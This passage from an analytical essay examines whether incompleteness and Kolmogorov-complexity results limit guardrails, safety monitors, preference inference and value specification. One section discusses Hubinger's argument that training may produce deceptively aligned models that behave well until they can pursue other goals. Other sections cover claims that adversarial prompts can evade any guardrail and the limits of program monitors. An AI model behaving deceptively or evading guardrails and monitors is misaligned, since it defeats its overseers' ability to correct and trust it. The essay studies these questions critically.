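- A program that searches the theorems of T for a contradiction runs forever if T is sound. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T cannot prove this if it contains enough arithmetic. Yet the program is only slightly longer than a description of T.
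- A program that enters an endless loop at its first instruction, followed by a million coin flips that it never reads, has a complexity of about a million bits. A proof that it runs forever takes a few lines.

### Attaching a proof to each case

Hasan's remedy is to add a fourth part to the string, a proof that the output complies with the policy. The verifier then only has to check this proof, and modern cryptographic methods can make the check very fast.

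But Hasan defined certification as the existence of a proof that the checker accepts. Requiring the developer to supply the proof does not change which cases have one, so the original verifier could already certify any case that the developer could prove compliant in T. The developer could use a stronger theory, but users would then have to trust its axioms. If the policy requires a program to run forever, some compliant cases would have no proof even in the stronger theory.

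Attached proofs still save the verifier from having to search for a proof. The cryptographic methods typically show that a particular program ran and returned a particular result. Using them to certify compliance directly therefore requires a program that checks the policy, and Hasan's corollary is false for any policy that a program can check.

### Vassilev's argument about guardrails

Hasan names Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) as a key inspiration. The paper applies Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem to guardrails, the rules and filters that stop a model from answering unacceptable prompts. A checker receives a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is valid. According to the main theorem, for every checker there is a true statement about the forbidden prompts for which it accepts no proof. Vassilev concludes that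 some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

The conclusion depends on which truth the checker cannot verify. Vassilev's example of a relevant truth is that prompt x is unacceptable under the policy, and a checker that missed such truths might let dangerous prompts through. But the proof uses a different statement, K(x) > n, which means that every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n. A guardrail does not need to establish a prompt's complexity to block it.

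Suppose a policy forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb", and a filter enforces it by searching for the word. There are infinitely many such prompts, with no upper limit on their complexity. Vassilev's theorem therefore applies, so for large n no sound theory can prove that any particular one of them has a complexity greater than n. The filter still blocks them all. Someone can ask about explosives without using the word, but that is a fault in the choice of policy rather than in its enforcement.

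The proof has two further weaknesses. Vassilev defines the forbidden prompts as those the policy classifies as unacceptable and blocks, so none of the prompts in the proof gets through. The proof's search program also checks the forbidden prompts one by one, which requires a program that can identify them. Searching through all strings would avoid this assumption, but the result would be Chaitin's theorem with no mention of a policy.

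A second theorem covers real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. In one of the two cases in its proof, each forbidden prompt has a program of up to n bits that prints it, so the statement that x has no such program is false for every forbidden prompt x. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem because the checker rejects the false statement, but the theorem promises a true one. Choosing n above the theory's threshold but well below the maximum prompt length often repairs the proof. A million-token window, at four characters per token and eight bits per character, holds 32 million bits, far above a threshold of a few thousand. The repaired theorem is still only about the complexity of prompts. With finitely many prompts, a perfect guardrail exists in principle for any fixed policy, because a table could list every forbidden prompt, although nobody could write it out.

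Vassilev also concludes that AI systems will never be able to prove some truths. This is correct for any system that works as a sound formal theory, but the unprovable truths that follow from the proof are again statements about K.

NIST, the US standards institute where Vassilev works, announced the paper in June 2026 and claimed that there will always be a way to make an AI system disregard its rules. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) repeated the claim. No technical rebuttal of either Vassilev or Hasan seems to have appeared. The claim is false as a general statement, because no prompt can defeat a guardrail that blocks everything. Vassilev recommends continuing to search for new attacks, updating the guardrails and preparing to recover quickly when an attack succeeds. This advice is sensible because attackers keep finding prompts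 that work, and it does not depend on Chaitin's theorem.

### Where incompleteness does apply

Legg does prove a theorem of the same kind, about predictors that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. Such a predictor must itself have a complexity of at least about n. For every sound theory T, there is a number m such that, when n is greater than m, T cannot prove that any particular program is such a predictor, even though infinitely many programs are.

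1. Write a program that searches the theorems of T for a statement of the form "p learns every sequence of complexity up to n" and prints p.
2. The program needs a fixed number of bits for the search and about log n + 2 log log n bits to state n.
3. If it found such a theorem, the complexity of p would be at most the length of this program.
4. But the complexity of p must be at least n minus a constant, which for large n is more than that length.

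If the fixed part takes 1,000 bits and n is 2,000, the whole program is about 1,018 bits long, so it cannot print anything with a complexity near 2,000. Legg estimates that m is on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of theory and reference machine, but does not calculate it.

Legg concludes that we cannot discover extremely powerful predictors mathematically, and extends this to systems that learn to act from rewards. However, the theorem covers only predictors that learn all sequences up to a given complexity, including those that are impossible to compute in practice. Legg also gives a short predictor for sequences that a program can compute reasonably fast, and proves that it works. Such a proof is possible because a simple program can predict these sequences.

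The difference between Legg's argument and the other two gives a general criterion. Let a be the length of a program that lists the theorems of T, and let q be the number of bits needed to state some property. If every object with the property has a complexity greater than

a + q + c,

where c is a constant for the search instructions, then T cannot prove that any particular object has the property. If it could, the search would find the first such theorem and print the object it names, using at most a + q + c bits.

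The criterion applies only if every object with the property has high complexity. A string of a million zeros satisfies the policy "the last bit is 0", and a prompt that consists only of the word "bomb" is a forbidden prompt. Both are simple, so the criterion does not apply to either policy.

### Which safety properties imply high complexity

Many safety requirements are prohibitions, such as never revealing a password, never giving instructions for a weapon or never spending more than a set amount. A program that refuses every request is only a few bits long and satisfies all of these, which is easy to prove. Chaitin's theorem therefore cannot show that such prohibitions are impossible to certify.

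The answer stays the same if the system must also be useful. Suppose that a program S can check any reply to any input, and that every input has at least one acceptable reply. A system can then try all replies in order and give the first one that S accepts. This would be far too slow in practice, but running time does not count toward K, so the system's complexity is at most K(S) plus a constant. Stating the property "always gives a reply that S accepts" takes at least about K(S) bits, because the statement has to specify S. Meeting this requirement therefore would not force the system's complexity above a + q + c, even if S had a billion bits.

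The criterion can apply when a short statement describes something that no simple program can do. Consider a monitor that examines other programs and says whether they ever take a harmful action. Suppose that someone wants to certify that it is right about every program of up to n bits, with no false alarms and no misses. Such a monitor must itself have a complexity of about n:

1. To find out whether a program p halts, build a program that simulates p harmlessly and takes a harmful action if p stops. Then ask the monitor about this new program.
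2. With the answers, run all programs of up to about n bits that halt, and print the first string that none of them prints.
3. This string has a complexity of more than about n. A program can produce it from the monitor, the number n and some fixed instructions, so the monitor must supply nearly all of those bits.

Stating the property for a given n takes a fixed number of bits plus the bits needed to specify n. Above a certain n, a sound theory therefore cannot prove that any particular monitor is perfect. But a monitor that is allowed to reject some harmless programs can be short and provably never approve a harmful one. For example, it can approve only programs that come with a proof that they are harmless.

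### Rice's theorem

An older result, Rice's theorem (1953), also limits the certification of prohibitions, and it does not depend on high complexity. It states that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Unlike a bound on K, this holds for algorithms of any length.

The proof reduces the halting problem to checking a property such as "never gives a forbidden reply". For any program p, one can write a second program that ignores its input, runs p, and gives a forbidden reply if p halts. The second program has the property exactly when p runs forever, so an algorithm that could decide whether any program has the property would solve the halting problem. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used a similar reduction for the question of whether a machine will harm humans.

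Ordinary rules for software agents are also of this kind. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives the examples of using only approved interfaces and staying within a refund limit. No automatic analysis can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether it follows such a rule.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, give a correct version of the limit on guardrails. They assume that a language model can produce any finite string and describe a policy as a set of forbidden outputs. They prove that a perfect guard, which stops all the forbidden outputs and no others, is possible exactly when an algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. If such an algorithm exists, the guard can run it. Conversely, if a perfect guard exists, it can be used to decide whether any string is forbidden, because every string is a possible output.

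This condition does not depend on the complexity of individual outputs. A ban on certain phrases meets it, but an idealised ban on false statements, or on code that would do harm when run, does not. If no algorithm can decide the policy, every guard misjudges infinitely many outputs. A guard can still block everything forbidden, but only by also blocking infinitely many permitted outputs. Amer and colleagues stress that the theorem sets no minimum for the average error, so a guard can still be accurate in ordinary use. They recommend setting a tolerated error rate for rules defined by meaning or effect, instead of requiring perfection.

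Any verifier that never makes a mistake must sometimes decline to answer. Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, construct a program that such a verifier cannot approve, although people who trust the verifier can prove that the program always halts. The program reads another program P and a supposed record of the verifier approving P. If the record is genuine, it runs P on the same two inputs and returns a different result from P. Otherwise it halts immediately.

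A program can be written that takes another program's code and a record of the verifier's approval, checks the record, and halts if it is invalid. If the record is valid, it runs the approved program on the same input and returns a different result. This program always halts if the verifier makes no mistakes, because every program the verifier approves halts. But the verifier cannot approve it, because the program, given its own code and approval record, would then have to return a result different from its own. Under additional conditions, the same argument works for the property of never entering a harmful state.

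The program in this construction is only slightly longer than the verifier's code, so the difficulty comes from self-reference, not high complexity. Adding this program to the verifier's approved list creates a new verifier, for which one can construct another such program. Panigrahy and Sharan note that the result is about the worst case, and that a verifier could still handle a vast number of interesting programs.

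### Proofs for particular systems

Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that decides whether any given program is safe, but developers usually need to certify only the system they plan to deploy. The theorem doesn't rule out a proof for that system, just as some programs can be proved to halt even though the halting problem is undecidable. But a safe system may have no proof of its safety, or none that anyone can find.

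Developers can improve their chances of proving a system safe by designing it to make the proof easier, as with the reply filter described earlier. To enforce a refund limit, they can send every refund through a small program that keeps a running total and rejects any payment that would take the total over the limit.

Amer and colleagues prove in general that a monitor that can see and stop each action before it happens enforces a policy exactly, provided an algorithm can decide which sequences of actions the policy forbids. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) points out that, without limits on which programs may run, a monitor cannot always predict whether a program is about to break a rule. The two results are compatible because predicting an action is harder than checking it once the program requests it.

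This solution works only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and an algorithm can recognise the forbidden ones. A payment limit meets the second condition, but a rule against causing harm does not, because whether an action causes harm may depend on what happens outside the system. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites recent audits that found deployed monitoring systems had gaps in coverage and could be evaded.

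### Restricting programs to those that halt

Another reply, which Gumbau Mezquita attributes to Melo and colleagues (2025), is to allow only finite systems that always halt. Halting alone is not enough, because no algorithm can decide, for all programs that always halt, whether they ever give a forbidden reply. For any program p, one can write a second program that reads a number k, runs p for k steps, and gives a forbidden reply if p has stopped by then. The second program halts on every input, but it gives a forbidden reply to some input exactly when p halts. Deciding whether it ever gives one would therefore decide whether p halts, which no algorithm can do for every p.

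If input length is also limited, the question becomes decidable, because one can test every input. A language model with a fixed context window and a maximum reply length meets both conditions if it has no outside tools or memory. But with 100,000 possible tokens and a window of a million, there are about 10^5,000,000 full-length prompts, far too many to test.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that this gives a guarantee for only one finite system at a time, while a system that modifies itself needs a guarantee for whatever finite form it takes next. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. The rule described earlier, which requires a separate proof for each change, avoids the need for one guarantee that covers every possible form.

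Automatic verification can be impractical in the worst case, even for finite systems. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a 2026 result by Bergsträßer and colleagues on a simplified type of transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Verifying even simple properties of these models is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* acknowledges that such results do not make every property of every restricted system hard to verify.

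## Comparing the description lengths of goals, values and safety rules

A proof that a system follows a rule is only as useful as the rule. Someone still has to write down what the system should aim for, or find a way for the system to learn it. Several arguments that this step will go wrong compare description lengths. They concern inferring a person's preferences from behaviour, the goals that training produces, and the length of a full statement of human values.

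### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer what people want from what they do, usually as a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. Most methods assume that people choose the best action, apart from random errors. But many human errors are systematic. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether an observer could infer the reward and the errors together.

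Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. All the person's skills, biases and mistakes belong to the planner. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows π completely, so the observer would learn nothing more by watching the person for longer.

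Suppose that someone exercises on Mondays and watches television every other evening. At least five pairs are compatible with this policy:

- The person values health and rest, and the planner gives too much weight to immediate comfort.
- The reward is zero for everything, and the planner returns this schedule whatever the reward.
- The reward is 1 for following the schedule and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
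- The reward is −1 for following the schedule and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.
- The person values illness and exhaustion, and the planner reverses the reward before making the same mistakes as in the first pair.

An assistant that tried to maximise the inferred reward would encourage exercise under the first pair, keep the person to the schedule under the third, and ruin the person's health under the last. Armstrong and Mindermann call the second, third and fourth pairs degenerate. Because a planner can ignore its input, every reward function belongs to some compatible pair. Using a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, they add that whatever the assistant does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

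### Why simplicity does not select the true pair

Giving more weight to simple hypotheses usually removes this kind of ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that it does not do so here, with K as the measure of simplicity:

1. Take any pair (p, R) that is compatible with π. A short program can apply p to R, which gives π.
2. Another short program can turn π into any of the degenerate pairs, for instance by combining "ignore the reward and return π" with a reward of zero.
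3. The K of each degenerate pair is therefore at most K(p, R) + c, where c covers the two short programs.
4. This holds for every compatible pair, including the simplest, so the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the minimum.

A short program can also convert any planner-reward pair into its reverse, which has a reversed planner and the opposite reward, and convert it back. The complexities of the two pairs therefore differ by at most a constant. For example, if the planner searches for the highest reward, the reversed planner searches for the lowest, which changes one comparison sign in the code.

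These results hold even though K is uncomputable, because they compare values of K without stating any of them. But a pair within c bits of the minimum may not be the simplest. If the true pair were 20 bits shorter than any other, weighting by simplicity would favour it over each rival by about a million to one. Armstrong and Mindermann can conclude that simplicity favours a degenerate pair only if the true pair is clearly more complex than the minimum, which they conjecture for three reasons. First, the true pair must record the exact size of every bias and account for differences such as the social security effect being stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, judgements about what counts as rational vary between cultures, between people, and even with the order of the questions. Third, nobody has found a simple way to derive preferences from behaviour, despite centuries of trying.

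These arguments make it plausible that the true pair is complex, but the policy is complex too. If the brain produced behaviour by planning towards a reward, the true pair could be the shortest description of the policy. Every degenerate pair would then contain the true pair inside its program for π and be slightly longer. Similarly, a "law" of physics could list every event that ever happens, but few people take this as a reason to distrust simplicity in physics.

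The post *Preferences and biases, the information argument* answers that biases and preferences together contain more information than the full policy. The difference can be stated exactly. Up to a constant,

K(p, R) = K(π) + K(p, R | π\*),

where π\* is the shortest program for π. The conjecture is true if the last term is large, and false if a short program can compute the true pair from π\*. That the policy leaves the pair undetermined is not enough, because a few extra bits might settle the choice. A proof for a particular person would need a lower bound on the last term. Chaitin's theorem also applies to conditional complexity, so no sound theory can prove such a bound above its threshold. Nor does anyone have a formal definition of the true pair.

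Machine dependence affects both sides of the argument. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that in a rigged language the true pair could have the one-symbol program "0", so they restrict their claim to languages in which the steps of the proof are short. Defenders of simplicity face the same problem if the true reward is simpler than its reverse by only a few bits, because another reasonable language may rank them the other way round. More data cannot resolve the disagreement, since the true pair and its reverse predict the same behaviour in every situation. Simplicity therefore gives no dependable reason to prefer a reward to its opposite, and this proved part of the argument is robust, while uncomputability weakens only the conjecture.

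### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people tend to want or what counts as a mistake. They argue that people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about each other's motives.

A single fact, such as that the person prefers health to illness, is enough to exclude the reversed pair. But for any finite list of such facts, some compatible pair has a reward that matches the list and is zero everywhere else, so the assumptions must also cover unlisted cases. The person's own statements, such as "I should have exercised", are part of the behaviour, and using them as evidence requires assuming that they are sincere and accurate. *Preferences and biases* suggests that if an AI system already understands human concepts, a simple reference to them might supply much of what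 is missing.

Another option is to make assumptions about the planner. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared people with different biases in simulations. When the observer wrongly assumed that errors were random, the inferred reward could be worse than no inference. When the observer knew the bias, irrational behaviour in three domains revealed more about the reward than rational behaviour did, because it varied more with the reward. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), earlier work found that combining several environments can reduce the ambiguity and more accurate models of behaviour reduce the error.

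Knowing the kind of planner does not always suffice. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies agents whose preference between a small early reward and a larger late one can change as the rewards come closer, which describes people better than the standard model does. It proves that, in general, the behaviour of such agents does not contain enough information to identify the policy that would be best for them.

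### Whether deceptive goals are simpler

Developers face a similar ambiguity with a trained model, since many goals could produce the same good behaviour during training. AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2022) argues in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that training tends to select deceptively aligned models, which perform well in training because this helps them pursue some other goal later. Developers cannot distinguish such a model by its training behaviour from one with the goals they intended, so the outcome depends on which of the two the training method is more likely to produce.

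*Does SGD produce deceptive alignment* distinguishes two kinds of aligned model. An internally aligned model has the training objective itself as its goal. A corrigibly aligned model has a goal that points to its own representation of that objective, much as a person can aim to do "whatever the contract requires" without memorizing the contract.

Hubinger's simplicity argument divides a model's complexity into three parts: its knowledge of the world, its method of planning, and its goal. All the models being compared need the first two, so the difference in their complexity comes from the goal. An internally aligned model has to contain the developers' exact objective, and Hubinger thinks there is only about one such goal. A deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one, because it can infer from its knowledge of the world that it should perform well for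 now.

RobertKirk, a commenter on the post, objects that a deceptive model must also represent the full training objective, because otherwise it could not pursue that objective during training. Its world knowledge must therefore contain the objective and some way of referring to it. An aligned model with the same knowledge can use that reference as its goal. If a model distinguishes a million concepts, for example, 20 bits are enough to pick out any one of them. A simpler goal could then save at most about 20 bits, however long a full statement of the objective would be.

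The number of possible goals could still matter. In a report on scheming, another name for this kind of deception, Joe Carlsmith discusses the argument that schemers can have many different goals, while the goals of other models must be benign. Combining this argument with simplicity means adding up the weights of all the goals in each group instead of comparing only the shortest ones. If each of a million goals takes 20 bits to describe and all but one lead to scheming, the schemers together have about a million times the weight of the aligned model. The combined argument requires that most goals lead to scheming and that training selects goals roughly in proportion to these weights.

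Belrose and Pope (2024) reject the counting argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, partly because similar reasoning makes false predictions elsewhere in deep learning. It implies that the networks with seven yes-or-no inputs described earlier should do no better than guessing on new inputs, but they did well when the target was simple. *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes the general form of a counting argument: if there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. Training can be such a reason.

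The example of the seven inputs refutes a count that treats all goals as equally likely, but not the weighted version, which already assumes a bias toward simplicity. The weighted version depends on whether a network's bias ranks goals in the way the argument requires.

### What language measures the simplicity of a goal

K is a poor fit for this argument because it measures the complexity of a function, while a goal is part of how a model computes that function. Two models that give the same output for every input have the same K, even if one is deceptive and the other is not. The earlier bounds for changing a single reply show that K can also be nearly equal for two models that differ only on a few inputs that never occur in training. The argument needs a measure of the internal algorithm's complexity relative to a particular network and training method.

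Things can rank very differently in that language than on a Turing machine. For example, the short program for perfect chess is far too slow for any practical network to run. Deception also takes computing time, since the model must repeatedly work out that good performance serves its real goal. K doesn't count this computation, but a network can do only a limited amount of it for each word it produces. RobertKirk adds that long-term planning may require a more capable model, in which case training could reach an aligned goal first.

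The training data matter too. Hubinger uses the example of image classifiers that could learn to recognise objects by colour or by shape, and tend to use colour. In the comments, the researcher Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, answers that such tendencies come largely from how developers prepare the images. Small random crops preserve an object's texture but often lose its shape, so networks trained on them learn texture, while networks trained on larger crops learn shape. Hubinger replies that what a network learns depends on both the data and the network's own tendencies. But if cropping can reverse the order, then whether texture is simpler than shape depends partly on how the images are prepared.

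Machine dependence is therefore the main weakness of the simplicity argument. Asked about training against deception, Hubinger wrote that he would be surprised if, in almost any training setup, only one or two bits separated deceptive from non-deceptive models. But even a 20-bit gap is far below the 2c needed to guarantee the same order on another reference machine. Experiments could directly measure which functions a given network and training method tend to produce, without using K. The existing experiments on small networks rank simple functions, not the goals of models that plan.

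### The complexity of human values

The complexity of value thesis, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made prominent, holds that human values have no short description. On this view, a few principles such as "maximise happiness" leave out things people care about, and a powerful system that followed those principles could destroy what they leave out. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2011 paper by Yudkowsky alongside similar arguments from philosophy, neuroscience and economics.

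Let v be a program that ranks outcomes as people would on reflection. The thesis is that K(v) is high. If v needs millions of bits, the choice of reference machine hardly matters, because the values of K(v) on reasonable machines should differ by far less than that. Uncomputability is a greater problem, because every sound formal theory has a threshold above which it cannot prove a lower bound on K(v). The thesis therefore rests on the failure of every simple proposal so far, which is reasonable evidence but doesn't rule out a short program that nobody has thought of.

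Even if K(v) is high, the relevant quantity for a system that has learned from human writing is K(v|D), where D is the human data available to the system. K(v|D) can be much smaller than K(v). Suppose D is a petabyte of text, or 8 × 10^15 bits, and one passage of a million bits states human values in full. Two numbers of about 53 bits each can mark where the passage begins and ends, so K(v|D) is at most about 106 bits plus a constant, although K(v) may be close to a million bits.

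No such passage is known to exist, and a short program that extracts values from data in some other way could be very hard to find. The example refutes only the inference that, because values are complex, the developer must supply many bits to specify them. Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture concerns the complexity of values given data. If it is true, a very short program cannot extract values from behaviour without further assumptions.

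*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) gives a definition of harm that is short in the same conditional sense. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than a default, and an alternative event would have led to a better one. The definition takes a few lines to state, given a model of causes and effects, a measure of how good each outcome is, and the default. Most of the complexity of human values lies in these inputs, above all in the measure of how good each outcome is.

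### A lower bound that depends on independent rewards

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a lower bound on the information a developer must provide. Their agent judges outcomes by a proxy, an imperfect version of the developer's true reward function, and is capable enough to find the policy that scores best. If its average true reward is to reach a safety threshold V, then under their assumptions

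information in the proxy about the true reward ≥ (1/a) × d(V, b).

The information is Shannon's mutual information, an average over possible reward functions, not K. The number a is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. The baseline b is close to the true reward from optimising an unrelated goal. The Kullback–Leibler divergence d is a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are. If V is 0.5 and b is 0.001, d is about 4 bits. If a is also one in a billion, the proxy needs at least about 4 billion bits.

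The factor 1/a arises because the developer does not know which outcomes will be attainable. In a simplified case, the outcomes fall into 1/a groups, and only one group turns out to be attainable. The proxy must therefore identify a good outcome in nearly every group, which takes about d bits per group.

The proof is valid, but it relies heavily on the assumption that the rewards of different outcomes are independent random draws, so that knowing one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other. Such a reward function is like the table of coin-flip answers described earlier. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known cells and all the outcomes in a cell have the same reward.

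The second bound depends on how attainable a whole cell is. For a coding agent that manages a power grid, Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping outcomes would hardly help, because outcomes in the same cell should be about equally attainable. This is doubtful for large cells. Suppose the power stays on in two futures that differ in the weather. The agent cannot choose the weather, so it may be unable to bring about either future in particular, but it can keep the power on in either. If "the power stays on" is one cell, a is close to 1 and the factor that made the bound enormous disappears.

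They also estimate that the developer would have to specify millions or billions of terabytes, partly because writing out a single outcome could take terabytes. But the bound counts the bits needed to pick out a safe outcome. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, this takes about ten bits, however long the outcome's full description is. The terabyte figure applies only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare.

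Neither uncomputability nor machine dependence affects this theorem. Its weakness is that it treats preferences as independent draws, while real preferences have far more structure. It also applies only to a fixed objective that scores outcomes. Marklund and colleagues prove that, even with a modest number of bits, a less capable agent can do better than an uninformed one. They suggest learning people's preferences during use as another remedy.

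### Safety rules that supposedly do not fit in a network

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes a stronger claim, presented as a theorem, that the Kolmogorov complexity of a truly safe policy exceeds the space available for safety rules in any feasible neural network. In the proof sketch, Yao argues that real-world safety combines many independent, arbitrary rules, such as statutes and taboos, that these rules are largely incompressible, and that storing them would leave too little room for general ability.

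Yao gives no figure for the rules or for the space. A million independent rules of 1,000 bits each would take up a billion bits, less than 0.1% of the 1.12-trillion-bit weights file in the earlier example. A billion such rules would nearly fill the file. Whether the theorem holds therefore depends on a number missing from the proof, and the paper's list of extended proofs does not include this theorem. A model could also look up statutes when it needs them, as lawyers do, instead of storing them in its weights.

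The claim that the rules are independent and incompressible is an assumption. Many laws share a purpose or repeat the same wording, so describing one shortens the description of others. An infinite list can also have a short description, as when a few rules of addition determine infinitely many sums. Yao's argument that nobody can list the infinitely many rules governing real-world behaviour therefore does not establish that those rules are complex. For a particular safe policy, Chaitin's theorem implies that the theory in use cannot prove the policy's complexity exceeds that theory's threshold.

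The paper contains a counterexample to its own claim. Yao defines a policy as perfectly safe if none of its outputs causes any harm. If refusing is harmless, the very short program that refuses every request is perfectly safe. In another theorem, Yao's example of the only safe function among 2^(2^m) possible ones is the function that always returns zero, which is extremely simple despite being so rare. Elsewhere the paper describes safety as "a highly compressible concept and thus rare". A useful policy that respects every law and custom may be very complex, but Yao's argument does not establish how complex.

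### Young's argument about the meaning of harm

Young (2025) argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that no specification can fully capture a concept such as harm. Young models the true meaning of harm as a random variable O with entropy H(O), and the system's specification as a variable I. Young's theorem states that whenever H(O) is greater than zero, I contains strictly less information about O than H(O).

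Young derives this from the "externality" of the concept and from the data processing inequality, a standard result that processing data cannot add information about their source. The inequality implies only that the information is at most H(O), and the two are equal whenever the specification determines O. For example, if O is a single fair coin flip and the specification records the result, both are one bit. The strict version therefore requires externality to mean that no specification ever determines the concept, which is the conclusion Young wants to prove.

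Even if the theorem were true, the missing information could be a thousandth of a bit or concern cases that never arise. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that "incompleteness alone does not establish an unsafe specification", because the danger of an omission depends on the task, the environment and the actions available.

Young proposes using the ratio of captured information to H(O) to measure how well a system is aligned. Suppose that half of all requests are harmful. A specification that classifies 99 per cent of both harmful and harmless requests correctly has a ratio of about 0.92. One that forbids everything has a ratio of zero, even though it never permits a harmful request. The ratio measures how well the specification tracks the concept, not how much harm the system can do.

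Young uses Shannon entropy, so the problems of machine dependence and uncomputability do not arise here. In practice, it is hard to decide what the randomness in O represents. Young suggests estimating it from disagreements between people who judge ethical cases. But if people disagree because a case has no settled answer, a specification that leaves the case open has not missed a fact about harm.

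Young proposes limiting what a machine can physically do, as a circuit breaker cuts off the current whatever commands the software sends. A limit on the force of a robot arm takes very few bits to state, and it holds even if the software's definition of "harm" is wrong. But a force limit does not prevent a robot from handing someone the wrong medicine, which takes almost no force.
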